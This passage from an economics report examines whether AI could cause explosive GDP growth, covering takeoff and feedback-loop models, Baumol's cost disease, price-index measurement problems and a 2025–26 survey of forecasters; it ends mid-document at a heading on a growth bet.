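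Their second argument requires no new technology. They calculate that an economy grows by more than 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 × *s*<sup>10/7</sup>, where *s* is the share of output that people save. Using 2023 hardware prices and a central estimate of the human brain's computing power, they put the cost at $15,000, so growth that fast would require a saving rate of about 20 percent. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computing, the cost is $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. The calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that depreciation is small. Cheaper chips would lower the required saving rate, and hardware costs were halving about every two and a half years.

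The third argument concerns a large one-off gain in output. If tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and AI makes the work in 90 percent of them almost free, output rises a hundredfold as people move to the remaining tasks. Automating the first tenth of tasks raises output by only 23 percent, while going from 80 to 90 percent automation quadruples it. If machines took over one percentage point of tasks each year, automation would add about 2 percentage points to annual growth in the first decade and 14 in the ninth.

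Against these arguments, they consider nine objections and judge how likely each is to prevent explosive growth.

| Objection | Likelihood of preventing explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | Unlikely | Countries would gain too much from AI to hold back together for decades |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Unlikely | Land and energy use could still grow about a hundredfold |
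| Automation is slow | Unlikely | Even a very large gap in computing needs should take no more than 30–40 years to cross |
| AI is too unreliable to work alone | Unlikely | It would have to leave a large share of tasks to people |
| Official statistics miss the growth | Unlikely | Statistical agencies would adapt to such a large change |
| Research gets harder than expected | Very unlikely | More AI workers could raise output without new ideas |
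| People prefer human-made goods | Very unlikely | Output could rise enormously even if people kept 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier inventions didn't accelerate growth | Very unlikely | None of them replaced labour in general |
| Physics limits output | Very unlikely | The economy is still far from those limits |

Their reply on slow automation is weaker than it appears in the table. A hundredfold gain spread evenly over 35 years adds only 13 percentage points to annual growth, so the transition becomes explosive only if the gain is much larger or comes mostly at the end. Their reply on land and energy implies about as much room for expansion as GATE's energy cap does, so fast growth would again be short-lived unless efficiency improved.

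Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do most or all human work, and they consider probabilities below 20 percent unreasonable. Their estimate depends on how the objections to explosive growth relate to each other. If "unlikely" meant 15 percent, "very unlikely" meant 5 percent, and the objections were independent, there would be a 36 percent chance that none of them held. They argue that the chance is higher because the objections tend to be correlated, since AI that is good at solving problems would find ways around several bottlenecks at once. Their introduction also gives even odds that both widespread automation and explosive growth will happen, which matches the conditional estimate only if widespread automation this century is almost certain.

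### From one loop to several

Davidson's 2023 takeoff model gives a central estimate of about three years to go from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. The estimate depends heavily on how much more effective computing power, which counts software improvements as additional computing, the second system requires than the first. His central assumption is about 10,000 times as much. Reaching that level in three years requires effective computing power to grow about 22-fold a year. At tenfold a year it would take four years, and at threefold more than eight.

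The other main sensitivities are how fast developers can increase spending on chips and how much additional AI labour speeds up software research, both of which drive that growth. The three years refer to AI capability, and GDP growth could take longer to rise.

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study what happens when automated research in one field speeds up research in another. Suppose λ/β is 0.6 for both software and chip design. If only better software increased the number of AI researchers, progress would slow. But better chips also allow more AI researchers to run, so the number in each field grows with the two improvements combined. In this simple case the ratios add to 1.2, so progress accelerates even though neither field could sustain acceleration alone.

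Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the loops together overcome diminishing returns. In one simulation, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other sectors produce a singularity within six years. The 5 percent is more informative than the date because it suggests that a strong software loop needs only a little automation elsewhere to spread. The six years don't include the time needed to automate software research, which the simulation assumes from the start. Bottlenecks don't prevent the singularity if machines take over tasks fast enough, so the pace of automation is the main uncertainty.

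Forethought, a research organisation, gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress by itself: 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The loops with better odds also involve more physical construction, so each cycle probably takes longer.

### Does today's feedback sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues define a *self-sustaining acceleration* as one in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in human research or training compute. In their models, fully automating research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because diminishing returns can outweigh its contribution. By contrast, the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that machines able to design better machines would "unquestionably" cause one.

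In the basic model, better algorithms affect further progress in two ways. They directly change how easy the next improvement is to find, and they make AI more capable, which helps with the research. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in algorithms directly raises the rate of further improvement by 0.5 percent. It also raises AI capabilities by 0.5 percent, and each 1 percent rise in capabilities raises the rate of improvement by 0.8 percent. The indirect effect is then 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 percent, which brings the total to 0.9 percent. Because the total is less than 1 percent, the percentage growth rate of algorithms gradually falls. If AI became more useful to researchers and the 0.8 rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 percent and the growth rate would rise.

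To test whether this is happening, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines AI systems' scores on many benchmarks. They estimate that a one-point rise in the index must make AI research at least 15 percent more productive for the acceleration to sustain itself. Reports of how much AI speeds up engineers' work suggest the gain has been about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, 9 percent compounds to a 2.4-fold gain in research productivity, compared with the fourfold gain required.

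The gain per point has been rising, so Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. Bottlenecks could stop the rise. If AI let researchers design experiments ten times as fast but the company had enough chips to run only twice as many, most new designs would wait in a queue. Shortages of training data or of computing power for the AI researchers themselves could cause similar delays, as could tasks that still require human judgement.

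Neither number is precise. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. The 9 percent is mild evidence against a self-sustaining acceleration today and little evidence either way about next year. Ord argues that even exact measurements of current returns couldn't confirm or rule out an explosion, because its course also depends on returns at levels of AI that nobody has reached. He suggests that AI companies also report their generation times.

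### Faster software and faster output

AI software has already improved far faster than GDP grows. Cunningham and colleagues report that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. An economy growing at 3 percent a year would have expanded by 23 percent over the same seven years.

Because software efficiency starts from a high growth rate, feedback could also raise its growth much sooner than it could raise TFP growth. With λ − β at 0.5 in both cases, software improving at its recent pace would take about two years to reach ten times its current growth rate, while TFP, starting from 1.3 percent a year, would take almost 140 years. Software may also have more favourable exponents. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds that AI software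 is probably improving faster than the research effort behind it is growing, so λ/β is probably above one, compared with 0.32 for American TFP. It concludes that AI able to fully automate its own development might produce dramatically better systems within months, even with fixed computing power.

Those months refer to progress in AI systems, not growth in output. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish *narrow* capabilities, such as improving AI training code, from *broad* ones that are useful across the economy. A loop can continue with narrow capabilities alone. AI could become extremely good at making its successors cheaper to train without getting any better at running a hospital. Ord notes that a model based on computing efficiency describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, but even unlimited copies of a system might not be able to do work that the original couldn't learn.

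Output can also accelerate without a software explosion. In Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument, software stops improving once it matches human workers. The economy still reaches 30 percent growth through a feedback loop in manufacturing rather than AI research, as it builds more computers to run that software.

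## Why rapid AI progress may raise measured output slowly

AI software has recently improved far faster than the world economy has grown. One reason is that when some kinds of work are automated, the remaining kinds still limit how fast output can grow. Another is that GDP gives little weight to things that have become very cheap and leaves out many that are free.

### Baumol's cost disease

A string quartet puts as many hours of work into a concert today as it did in 1800. But musicians now earn far more, because few people would play for the wages of 1800 when other jobs pay much better. Concerts have therefore become expensive compared with manufactured goods. Economists call this effect Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in 1967. According to Price of Thinking's *Productivity growth*, industries that improve slowly, such as care, education and construction,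 take a growing share of spending because their relative prices rise and people can't do without what they provide.

In a simple model economy, people spend half their income on software and half on care. Labour is the only input, and workers can change jobs freely. The productivity of software workers grows at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year, while that of care workers stays the same. Growth then depends on how readily buyers replace software with care, or care with software, when prices change (the elasticity of substitution).

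| Year | Software's share of spending, elasticity 0.5 | Growth | Output | Software's share of spending, elasticity 2 | Growth | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5% | 1 | 50% | 5% | 1 |
| 10 | 38% | 3.8% | 1.5 | 73% | 7.3% | 1.9 |
| 20 | 27% | 2.7% | 2.1 | 88% | 8.8% | 4.2 |
| 30 | 18% | 1.8% | 2.7 | 95% | 9.5% | 10.5 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, growth falls to 1.8 percent by year 30 because software has become a small part of the economy, even though it still improves as fast as in year 0. Most workers have moved into care, and output can never exceed four times its starting level. With an elasticity of 2, people spend more on software as it gets cheaper, and growth approaches 10 percent.

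The history of computers supports the lower elasticity. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. Over a longer period, the number of transistors on a chip has risen about 50-million-fold. Computing became so cheap that people spend a smaller share of income on far more of it. However, the data come from 2024 and predate most of the current spending on AI data centres.

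Harford (2025) points out in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* that an economist in the late 1960s could have given good reasons to expect growth to double. Calculation was getting much cheaper, more people were going to university, and engineers were using computers to design better computers. Yet American growth slumped after 1970. The cost disease is only one possible explanation, but the episode shows that a technology can improve extremely quickly for decades without causing equally fast growth in output.

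### When some work becomes free

*From AI boom to economic bust* (2026), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, argues that AI could double productivity in manufacturing, law and banking and still raise total output by only 20 percent, because those industries make up about a fifth of the American and British economies. If their products complement everything else, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, the gain is only about 13 percent.

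In the limiting case, the affected tasks become free. Let *s* be their share of total costs and σ the elasticity of substitution between tasks, with σ below one. If everyone stays in their old job, output rises by a factor of (1 − *s*)<sup>−σ/(1−σ)</sup>, because the free tasks no longer hold back the others. If the people who used to do those tasks can move to the remaining ones, each remaining task gets 1/(1 − *s*) times as much labour. Multiplying the two effects gives

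$$\frac{Y_{\text{after}}}{Y_{\text{before}}}=(1-s)^{-\frac{1}{1-\sigma}}$$

| Share of costs that becomes free | People stay in their jobs, σ = 0.5 | People move, σ = 0.5 | People move, σ close to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| 33% | 1.5 | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 10 |

*Output as a multiple of its earlier level. The last two columns assume that people can do any remaining task.*

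The top two rows match examples in Jones and Tonetti's paper. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so even infinitely productive programming would raise output by only about 2 percent if other workers carried on as before. Office work and other cognitive labour might account for a third of GDP, and making all of it free would raise output by 50 percent. Jones and Tonetti estimate that this would add around 5 percentage points to annual growth if it happened over a decade, though the figure is closer to 4 with compounding.

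Once a task is cheap, making it even cheaper adds little to output. When σ is close to zero, a tenfold fall in the cost of half of all work raises output by 82 percent, and a ten-thousandfold fall raises it by just under 100 percent. After the tenfold fall, AI could therefore become another thousand times cheaper at the same tasks and add only about 10 percent to output.

These bottlenecks limit the level of output, but growth also depends on how quickly the gain arrives. When σ is 0.5, making half of all work free raises output fourfold. This adds 13.9 percentage points a year to continuously compounded growth if the gain is spread over 10 years, and 4.6 points if it is spread over 30. When σ is close to zero, output only doubles, which adds 6.9 points a year over 10 years or 2.3 over 30. Growth can therefore reach double digits despite strong bottlenecks, provided AI takes over a large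 share of work within about a decade.

### What past automation suggests

Jones and Tonetti estimate how automation has contributed to growth since 1950 and use the results to simulate the future. In their model, either a person or a machine can do each task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so slowly improving tasks are "weak links" that hold back the whole economy.

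Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches as soon as the machine costs the same as the worker. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. If the machine's productivity grows 5 percentage points a year faster than the worker's, and wages and machine prices stay the same, after ten years it does the task for about 39 percent less than the worker would.

In American private business, machines' productivity at their tasks grew at least 6.2 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. TFP grew by 1.2 percent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if machines had improved just as quickly but had taken over no new tasks after 1950, TFP growth would have been at least 1.5 percentage points lower, eliminating all of it. Machines would have become far better at the same third of tasks, and capital's share of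 income would have fallen to 0.4 percent. A similar calculation that freezes automation in 1987 removes at least 95 percent of TFP growth in the software industry, 74 percent in car manufacturing and 30 percent in computer manufacturing.

The weakest part of the evidence is the estimated share of tasks that machines do. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge when machines had taken over each one. Its answers put the share in private business at 33 percent in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year. If the true rate were half as high, freezing automation in 1950 would have eliminated at least 45 percent of TFP growth instead of all of it. Jones and Tonetti describe the January 2026 version of the paper as very preliminary and expect its numbers to change.

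In the simulations of future growth, automation speeds up both production and research. In the baseline, AI continues the historical pattern of automation. A second simulation adds a one-off 25 percent increase in research productivity.

| Year | Growth of output per person, baseline | Output compared with trend, baseline | Growth with better research | Output compared with trend, better research |
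|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 1.8% | 1.04 | 2.7% | 1.22 |
| 2060 | 2.4% | 1.19 | 3.6% | 1.73 |
| 2080 | 3.1% | 1.55 | 4.9% | 3.05 |
| 2100 | 4.3% | 2.45 | 7.3% | 7.71 |

*The trend is constant growth of 1.4 percent a year from 2020.*

In the model, growth follows nearly the same path for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. After that, growth explodes if automation is complete and falls to 0.5 percent a year if it isn't. The feedback is strong enough to produce an explosion, but a simplified version of the model takes 178 years to reach it because growth starts at only 1.4 percent.

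Jones and Tonetti base the simulation's parameters on 70 years of data, which makes it useful but may also lead it to understate AI's effect. The results depend heavily on treating AI as a continuation of past automation. In the second simulation, a 25 percent improvement in research productivity raises the gain by 2040 from 4 percent to 22 percent, though Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the size of the improvement is arbitrary. To match the historical data, the model also needs a drag of 1.5 percent a year from causes unrelated to machines or workers' skills. The simulation assumes that this drag gradually fades, so some of the acceleration in growth is unrelated to automation.

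### Five assumptions behind double-digit growth

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think AI capabilities will grow explosively without GDP doing the same. They are responding to predictions such as that of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could raise growth to 10–15 percent a year. They agree that a textbook growth model can produce such rates, but consider them extremely unlikely in advanced economies over the next 10 to 15 years. They call 4–5 percent a much more reasonable baseline, though they don't offer it as a forecast, and have bet money that growth will stay well below the most extreme predictions.

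One way to choose a growth rate is to decide first how much richer you expect the world to be in 15 years. Becoming twice as rich requires average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 percent. Because growth would probably rise gradually, the final rate would have to be higher than the average. If growth rose in a straight line from 2 percent, it would have to reach about 7 percent by the fifteenth year for output to double.

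A baseline of 4–5 percent is far higher than most institutional forecasts and well above Jones and Tonetti's simulations, but it is close to Korinek and colleagues' "substantial" scenario for 2030.

Moll and Imas argue that double-digit growth requires five assumptions to hold at once, including fast, economy-wide automation. Social Europe's *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026) argues that even in office work, AI may automate less than it appears to. Unlike a spreadsheet's arithmetic, AI's text can be convincing but wrong, so an expert has to check it. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a court motion containing citations that AI had made up, and the opposing lawyers noticed. If a brief used to take eight hours to write and two to check, and AI writes it in minutes but checking now takes six hours, the lawyer's output rises by only about two-thirds. Firms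 also take time to adopt even reliable tools.

Another assumption is that people keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, and Baumol's cost disease is the main reason to doubt it. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* summarises Imas's view that spending will move towards goods and services that customers value partly because people provide them. Many jobs also combine cognitive work with physical and social work, so much of the job remains even if AI makes the cognitive part cheap. Notes on a talk at Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance predict that jobs in which AI does nearly everything will remain a few percent of the total, while work that depends on authority or personal contact will keep a double-digit share. Scarce land, energy and materials could also take a growing share of spending, even if customers didn't care who did the work.

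Firms also have to invest to produce the output, and someone has to buy it. Total income is always enough to buy total output, because every sale is income to someone. But if automation moves income from workers to owners who neither spend nor invest it, firms may see weak sales and stop expanding. Firms also need to find uses for their extra capacity. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) observes that few studies of AI examine what the higher productivity will be used for.

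Moll and Imas also list the absence of AI-driven cyber incidents that destroy economic value. A single attack that permanently cut output by 10 percent would cancel roughly one year of 10 percent growth. Attacks would keep average growth low for a decade only if the damage kept mounting or fear of attacks stopped firms from using AI.

Their remaining assumption is that AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively. This would help, but double-digit growth doesn't require it. Growth reaches 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's model through automation and investment alone. Making half of all work free within ten years would also be enough if people could move to the remaining tasks. Double-digit growth therefore doesn't require all five assumptions. The number of required conditions matters because their probabilities multiply. Five independent conditions that are each 70 percent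 likely have a 17 percent chance of all holding, while three have a 34 percent chance.

Moll and Imas suggest that people in AI expect too much growth because they extrapolate from their own surroundings. This is plausible because a software engineer whose whole job has changed within a year works in an industry that produces only about 2 percent of GDP.

### Robots and new spending habits

Bottlenecks last only as long as people have to do the remaining tasks, and capable robots could do many of them. If σ is 0.5 and machines cost almost nothing to run, potential output quadruples each time the share of work that needs people halves. As in Korinek and Suh's model, adding 10 points to annual growth would then require automating 5 percent of the remaining tasks every year. People's share would halve about every 14 years at that rate, compared with about every 41 years at the 1.7 percent rate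 that Jones and Tonetti estimate for the past.

Automating office work alone could bring growth close to double digits under favourable conditions. If the third of GDP that pays for cognitive labour became free over ten years and everyone found other work, the formula gives 8 percentage points of extra growth a year. With today's stock of machinery, the figure would be about 7, because the people who moved would have less equipment to work with. If nobody moved to other work, it would be 4. The forecast therefore depends as much on how easily people can change occupations, such as from accountant to carer or electrician, as on whether robots arrive.

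Supporters of explosive growth also consider bottlenecks. Tasks complement each other in Epoch AI's GATE model too, but Potlogea and Ho found that growth still becomes very fast well before full automation. The notes from Princeton, by contrast, predict that relational work will cap the gains. But if people permanently kept 20 percent of today's work, and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) were 0.5, the cap would still be 25 times current output.

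Another reply is that spending might move towards automated goods instead of away from them. Computers' falling share of income reflects what people chose to buy as one kind of machine got cheaper, but AI might create things that people would spend much more on, such as treatments for ageing. A richer population might prefer these to more concerts or restaurant meals. If so, growth in the example of software and care would rise towards 10 percent instead of falling towards zero.

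The case for robots is strong over several decades but weaker over Moll and Imas's 10 to 15 years, because manufacturers would have to develop the robots and build enough of them to replace a large share of physical work in that time. The argument about spending has less evidence, because past data can't show how people would spend on products that don't exist yet.

### How price indexes weigh cheap goods

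If a shortage of surgeons limits the number of operations, patients go without care. But GDP can also barely rise when people do get more of something, because of how statisticians add up quantities of different goods. In *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, Trammell describes growth in real consumption as an average of the growth in each good's quantity, weighted by its share of spending. If a good accounts for 20 percent of spending, 1 percent more of it adds 0.2 percent to the total.

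Measured output growth depends on which year's prices are used as weights. A fixed-basket measure values every year's output at one year's prices. A chained index updates the prices each year and multiplies the year-to-year growth factors together.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units each of computing and childcare, at $1 per unit. Each year, the quantity of computing doubles and its price falls by 75 percent, while nothing changes in childcare.

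| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity of computing | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 700% |
| Price of computing | $1 | $0.25 | $0.06 | $0.016 | |
| Spending on computing | $100 | $50 | $25 | $12.50 | |
| Output growth at year-0 prices | | 50% | 67% | 80% | 350% |
| Output growth, chained at the previous year's prices | | 50% | 33% | 20% | 140% |
| Output growth at year-3 prices | | 1.5% | 3.0% | 5.9% | 11% |

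The same quantities give total growth of 350 percent at year-0 prices, 140 percent in the chained index and 11 percent at final-year prices. At year-0 prices, growth accelerates because every new unit of computing still counts as $1. In the chained index, growth slows because computing's share of spending falls from 50 percent to 11 percent. American statisticians measure growth between consecutive years at both years' prices and average the two results, which would give total growth of 84 percent. The choice of index can therefore determine whether output has doubled, the event on which Christiano's definition of a slow takeoff depends.

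A chained index correctly gives cheap goods a small weight, because its weights reflect what people will pay for a little more of each good. Nobody would pay the original price for the 800th unit of computing, so valuing output at year-0 prices exaggerates the gain. Much of the slowdown in chained growth therefore reflects a real shortage of childcare.

Trammell shows that an index of this kind tracks people's wellbeing only if everyone has the same preferences and divides their spending in the same proportions however rich they are. In reality, rich people spend a smaller share of their income on food than poor people do. When these conditions don't hold, measured growth can depend on the order in which technologies arrive, even if the final quantities are the same. Suppose cheap computing raises childcare's share of spending from 50 to 80 percent, but more childcare doesn't change the shares.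 A 10 percent increase in childcare then raises measured output by 8 percent if it comes after cheap computing, but by only 5 percent if it comes before.

### Output that GDP misses

New products can improve people's lives without raising measured growth. In one of Trammell's examples, an economy produces only food until somebody invents string quartets. To put numbers on this example, suppose food output grows by 3 percent a year, and quartets soon take a fifth of spending but grow by only 1 percent. Measured growth falls to 2.6 percent, although people can now have music as well as food. An AI system that provided an entirely new kind of medical treatment could have a similar effect, because there would be no earlier price to compare it with.

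Free services pose a more direct problem. GDP values most goods at market prices, so it omits the value of services that people use for free. The Adam Smith Institute's *We don’t believe the productivity numbers about AI* gives the example of WhatsApp and Messenger, which provide free calls to about 4 billion people with a few hundred engineers. The serious omission is the value of those calls to users. The paper also argues that free calls lower measured productivity, because the engineers' hours count as labour while their output counts as nothing. This is slightly overstated, because their employer earns advertising revenue and a few hundred people are too few to affect national statistics.

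GDP also leaves out most work that households do for themselves. If a family stops paying an accountant $300 to prepare its tax return and gets the same return from a $20 AI subscription, statisticians record $280 less output unless they treat the switch as a fall in the price of tax advice. The accountant can do other work, but it may not show up in GDP immediately. GDP would count the family's purchase of a household robot, but not the cooking and cleaning the robot did. Trammell thinks statisticians could in principle fix the omission of free services and household work by estimating a price for each. He thinks the deeper problem is that people have different preferences and divide their spending differently depending on how rich they are.

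Even paid work can be difficult to measure. Brookings' *Machines of mind* (2023) predicts that official statistics will capture only part of AI's benefit because knowledge workers' output is hard to count. For instance, statisticians often measure a public school's output by its running costs, so if a teacher used AI to give better feedback, the improvement would add nothing to GDP.

Measurement can also make AI's contribution look too large. The IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026) points out that GDP counts investment in AI equipment immediately, before anyone knows how productive it will be. But companies often record spending on training models and refining data as a running expense instead of an investment, which leaves part of what they are building out of GDP. A boom in data centres could still raise measured growth for a few years while AI did little for consumers, and growth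 could then fall when construction slowed, even as the benefits increased.

None of this could plausibly hide explosive growth in the production of ordinary goods. If true growth were 20 percent a year and measured growth were 3 percent, then after ten years uncounted output would be about 3.6 times measured GDP. Free software and better teaching could account for a gap of a percentage point or two in annual growth, but a 17-point gap would require people to value unpriced services far more than all their housing, food, transport and paid healthcare combined.

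## What forecasters, markets and current data suggest

Growth of 20 percent a year would be obvious in the national accounts, and AI has not produced anything like it so far. So evidence about the coming decades has to come from people's expectations, their bets and investments, and any early signs in current data. Nearly all of this evidence concerns the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output.

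### A survey of five groups

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 27 people who work at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average.

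Respondents first judged which of three scenarios would best describe AI in 2030.

| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do by 2030 | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unloading dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Almost all freelance software jobs that take five days; driving anywhere a person can | 47% | 42% | 41% |
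| Rapid | Most cognitive and physical tasks, better than people | 14% | 13% | 18% |

*Average probabilities.*

AI experts (company staff and policy researchers) gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 percent chance. A capability counted only if AI could provide it as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios did not specify how many firms would use it.

Respondents then forecast US growth, both overall and on the assumption that the rapid scenario comes true.

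| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, rapid scenario | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

*Median forecasts of average annual GDP growth.*

The economists' forecast of 2.5 percent growth is close to the American average of 2.4 percent in 2021–25, but higher than eight of the nine official and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected for 2025–29. Those eight range from 1.9 to 2.1 percent, and the ninth, from the White House budget office, is 2.8 percent. For 2045–49, the two available forecasts are 1.3 and 1.6 percent, about a point lower than the economists expect.

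The sample is small and probably unusual. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, and only about 3 percent finished the survey. Only two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. The researchers reweighted the economists by experience and region, but that can't correct the bias if people who find AI especially interesting, or especially overrated, were more willing to spend eight hours on the survey.

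### One extra point of growth

After 25 years, an economy growing at 3.5 percent a year is 27 percent larger than one growing at 2.5 percent, since (1.035/1.025)<sup>25</sup> is 1.27. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, gives a gap of 25 percent in 2050, with GDP at $54.7 trillion instead of $43.7 trillion. This gap is slightly smaller because growth in the rapid scenario starts at 3.3 percent and rises gradually. If the United States would otherwise still produce 26 percent of world output, and its extra growth had no effect on other countries, an American economy 27 percent larger would raise world output by about 7 percent.

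These forecasts are far below the growth required for a slow takeoff on Christiano's definition, which is an average of at least 19 percent a year for four years. Even in the rapid scenario, AI experts see only a 10 percent chance of growth above 9.3 percent in 2045–49.

But the survey asked about growth only in 2025–29 and 2045–49, and the 2050 figures assume that growth moves smoothly from one period to the other. If growth were 10 percent a year throughout the 2030s and then fell back to 2.5 percent, the economy would end up twice as large as without the boom, and both of the economists' overall forecasts could still be right.

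### Why economists expect modest growth

The economists' overall forecast is consistent with their views on AI. They expect growth of 2.0 percent in 2025–29 if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighted by the probabilities they gave, those rates average about 2.5 percent. The small effect they expect from AI that outperforms people at most tasks needs explaining.

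The most common reason in their written answers was slow adoption. Economists pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They expect generative AI to assist with 10 percent of working hours in 2030, up from about 3 percent in 2024, and with only 24 percent if the rapid scenario comes true. By 2050, they expect 40 percent overall and 62 percent in the rapid scenario.

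They also mentioned trade wars, ageing populations, lower immigration, climate change and shortages of chips and electricity. Some doubted that any developed country could sustain double-digit growth, since none has before. Others thought rapid progress could reduce output by causing unrest or by leading many people to stop working. In the rapid scenario, the forecasters expect the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from about 62 percent to 55 percent by 2050. This is why they forecast that labour productivity will grow by 4.0 percent but GDP by only 3.5 percent.

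Slow adoption explains the 2030 forecast well but the 2050 forecast less well. If AI could do most work in 2030 but firms needed twenty years to adopt it, much of the gain would arrive in the 2040s, and growth should then be higher than the 3.5 percent forecast for 2045–49. Growth that low would require strong bottlenecks, very slow adoption or a boom that had already ended. In the forecasts, output also still depends heavily on the number of workers, whereas in models of full automation it hardly does.

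Karger and colleagues suggest as another explanation that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical growth rates the survey displayed prominently. The most optimistic fifth of respondents tended to expect AI to make major scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh demographic and political problems. A few questioned whether American GDP would still be a meaningful measure if the economy expanded into space or the United States no longer existed.

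### Do they disagree about AI or about economics?

Economists disagree about how fast AI will progress. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7 percent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 percent or more. But this disagreement has little effect on their growth forecasts. Moving 13 percentage points of probability, roughly the difference between those two figures, from the slow scenario to the rapid one raises expected growth in 2025–29 by less than 0.2 points. Even when they all assume rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts runs from 2.9 to 4.5 percent.

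Karger and colleagues separate the sources of variation in the economists' forecasts statistically.

| Source of variation in GDP growth forecasts | 2025–29 | 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
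| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Nearly all the disagreement is therefore about what AI would do to the economy. Individual forecasters' uncertainty is several times larger than both kinds of disagreement combined. In the rapid scenario, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth in 2045–49 is 1 to 7 percent.

Cunningham, who compiled published forecasts, had reached the opposite conclusion, writing that the disagreement is "about the AI, not about the economics". Both findings may be right, because they cover different people. His compilation includes forecasts of 30 percent growth, which hardly anyone in the survey expects.

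The split is also less reliable for 2045–49 than it looks, because the scenarios describe AI only up to 2030. If one economist expects AI to stall in 2031 and another expects it to keep improving for two decades, the calculation counts their disagreement as economic. The "rapid" scenario also covers a wide range, from AI that barely beats people at most tasks to AI that is far more capable. Karger and colleagues think differing interpretations had a limited effect, since the written answers described fairly similar kinds of AI.

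### Newer results

Forecasts of AI progress have since become somewhat faster, but forecasts of growth have changed little. Karger and colleagues report that a separate panel run by the institute in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities but made similar economic forecasts. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a more recent result from the institute, in which about four in five people in each group surveyed thought the world would change little between 2026 and the end of 2030. That question wasn't about GDP, so the result is compatible with growth of either 2 or 4 percent.

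These groups may be too cautious about AI. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. He finds that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Among the groups he considers, mainly the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and only slightly.

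Correcting for this would not by itself turn the survey into a forecast of explosive growth. If economists raised the probability of rapid progress from 14 to 50 percent and left their other answers alone, their expected growth rate for 2025–29 would rise from about 2.5 to 2.8 percent. For growth to be explosive, they would also have to be underestimating how much rapid progress raises growth. Their record of underestimating benchmark scores is weak evidence of that, because a new model raises benchmark scores immediately but not GDP.

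### A bet on 15 percent growth

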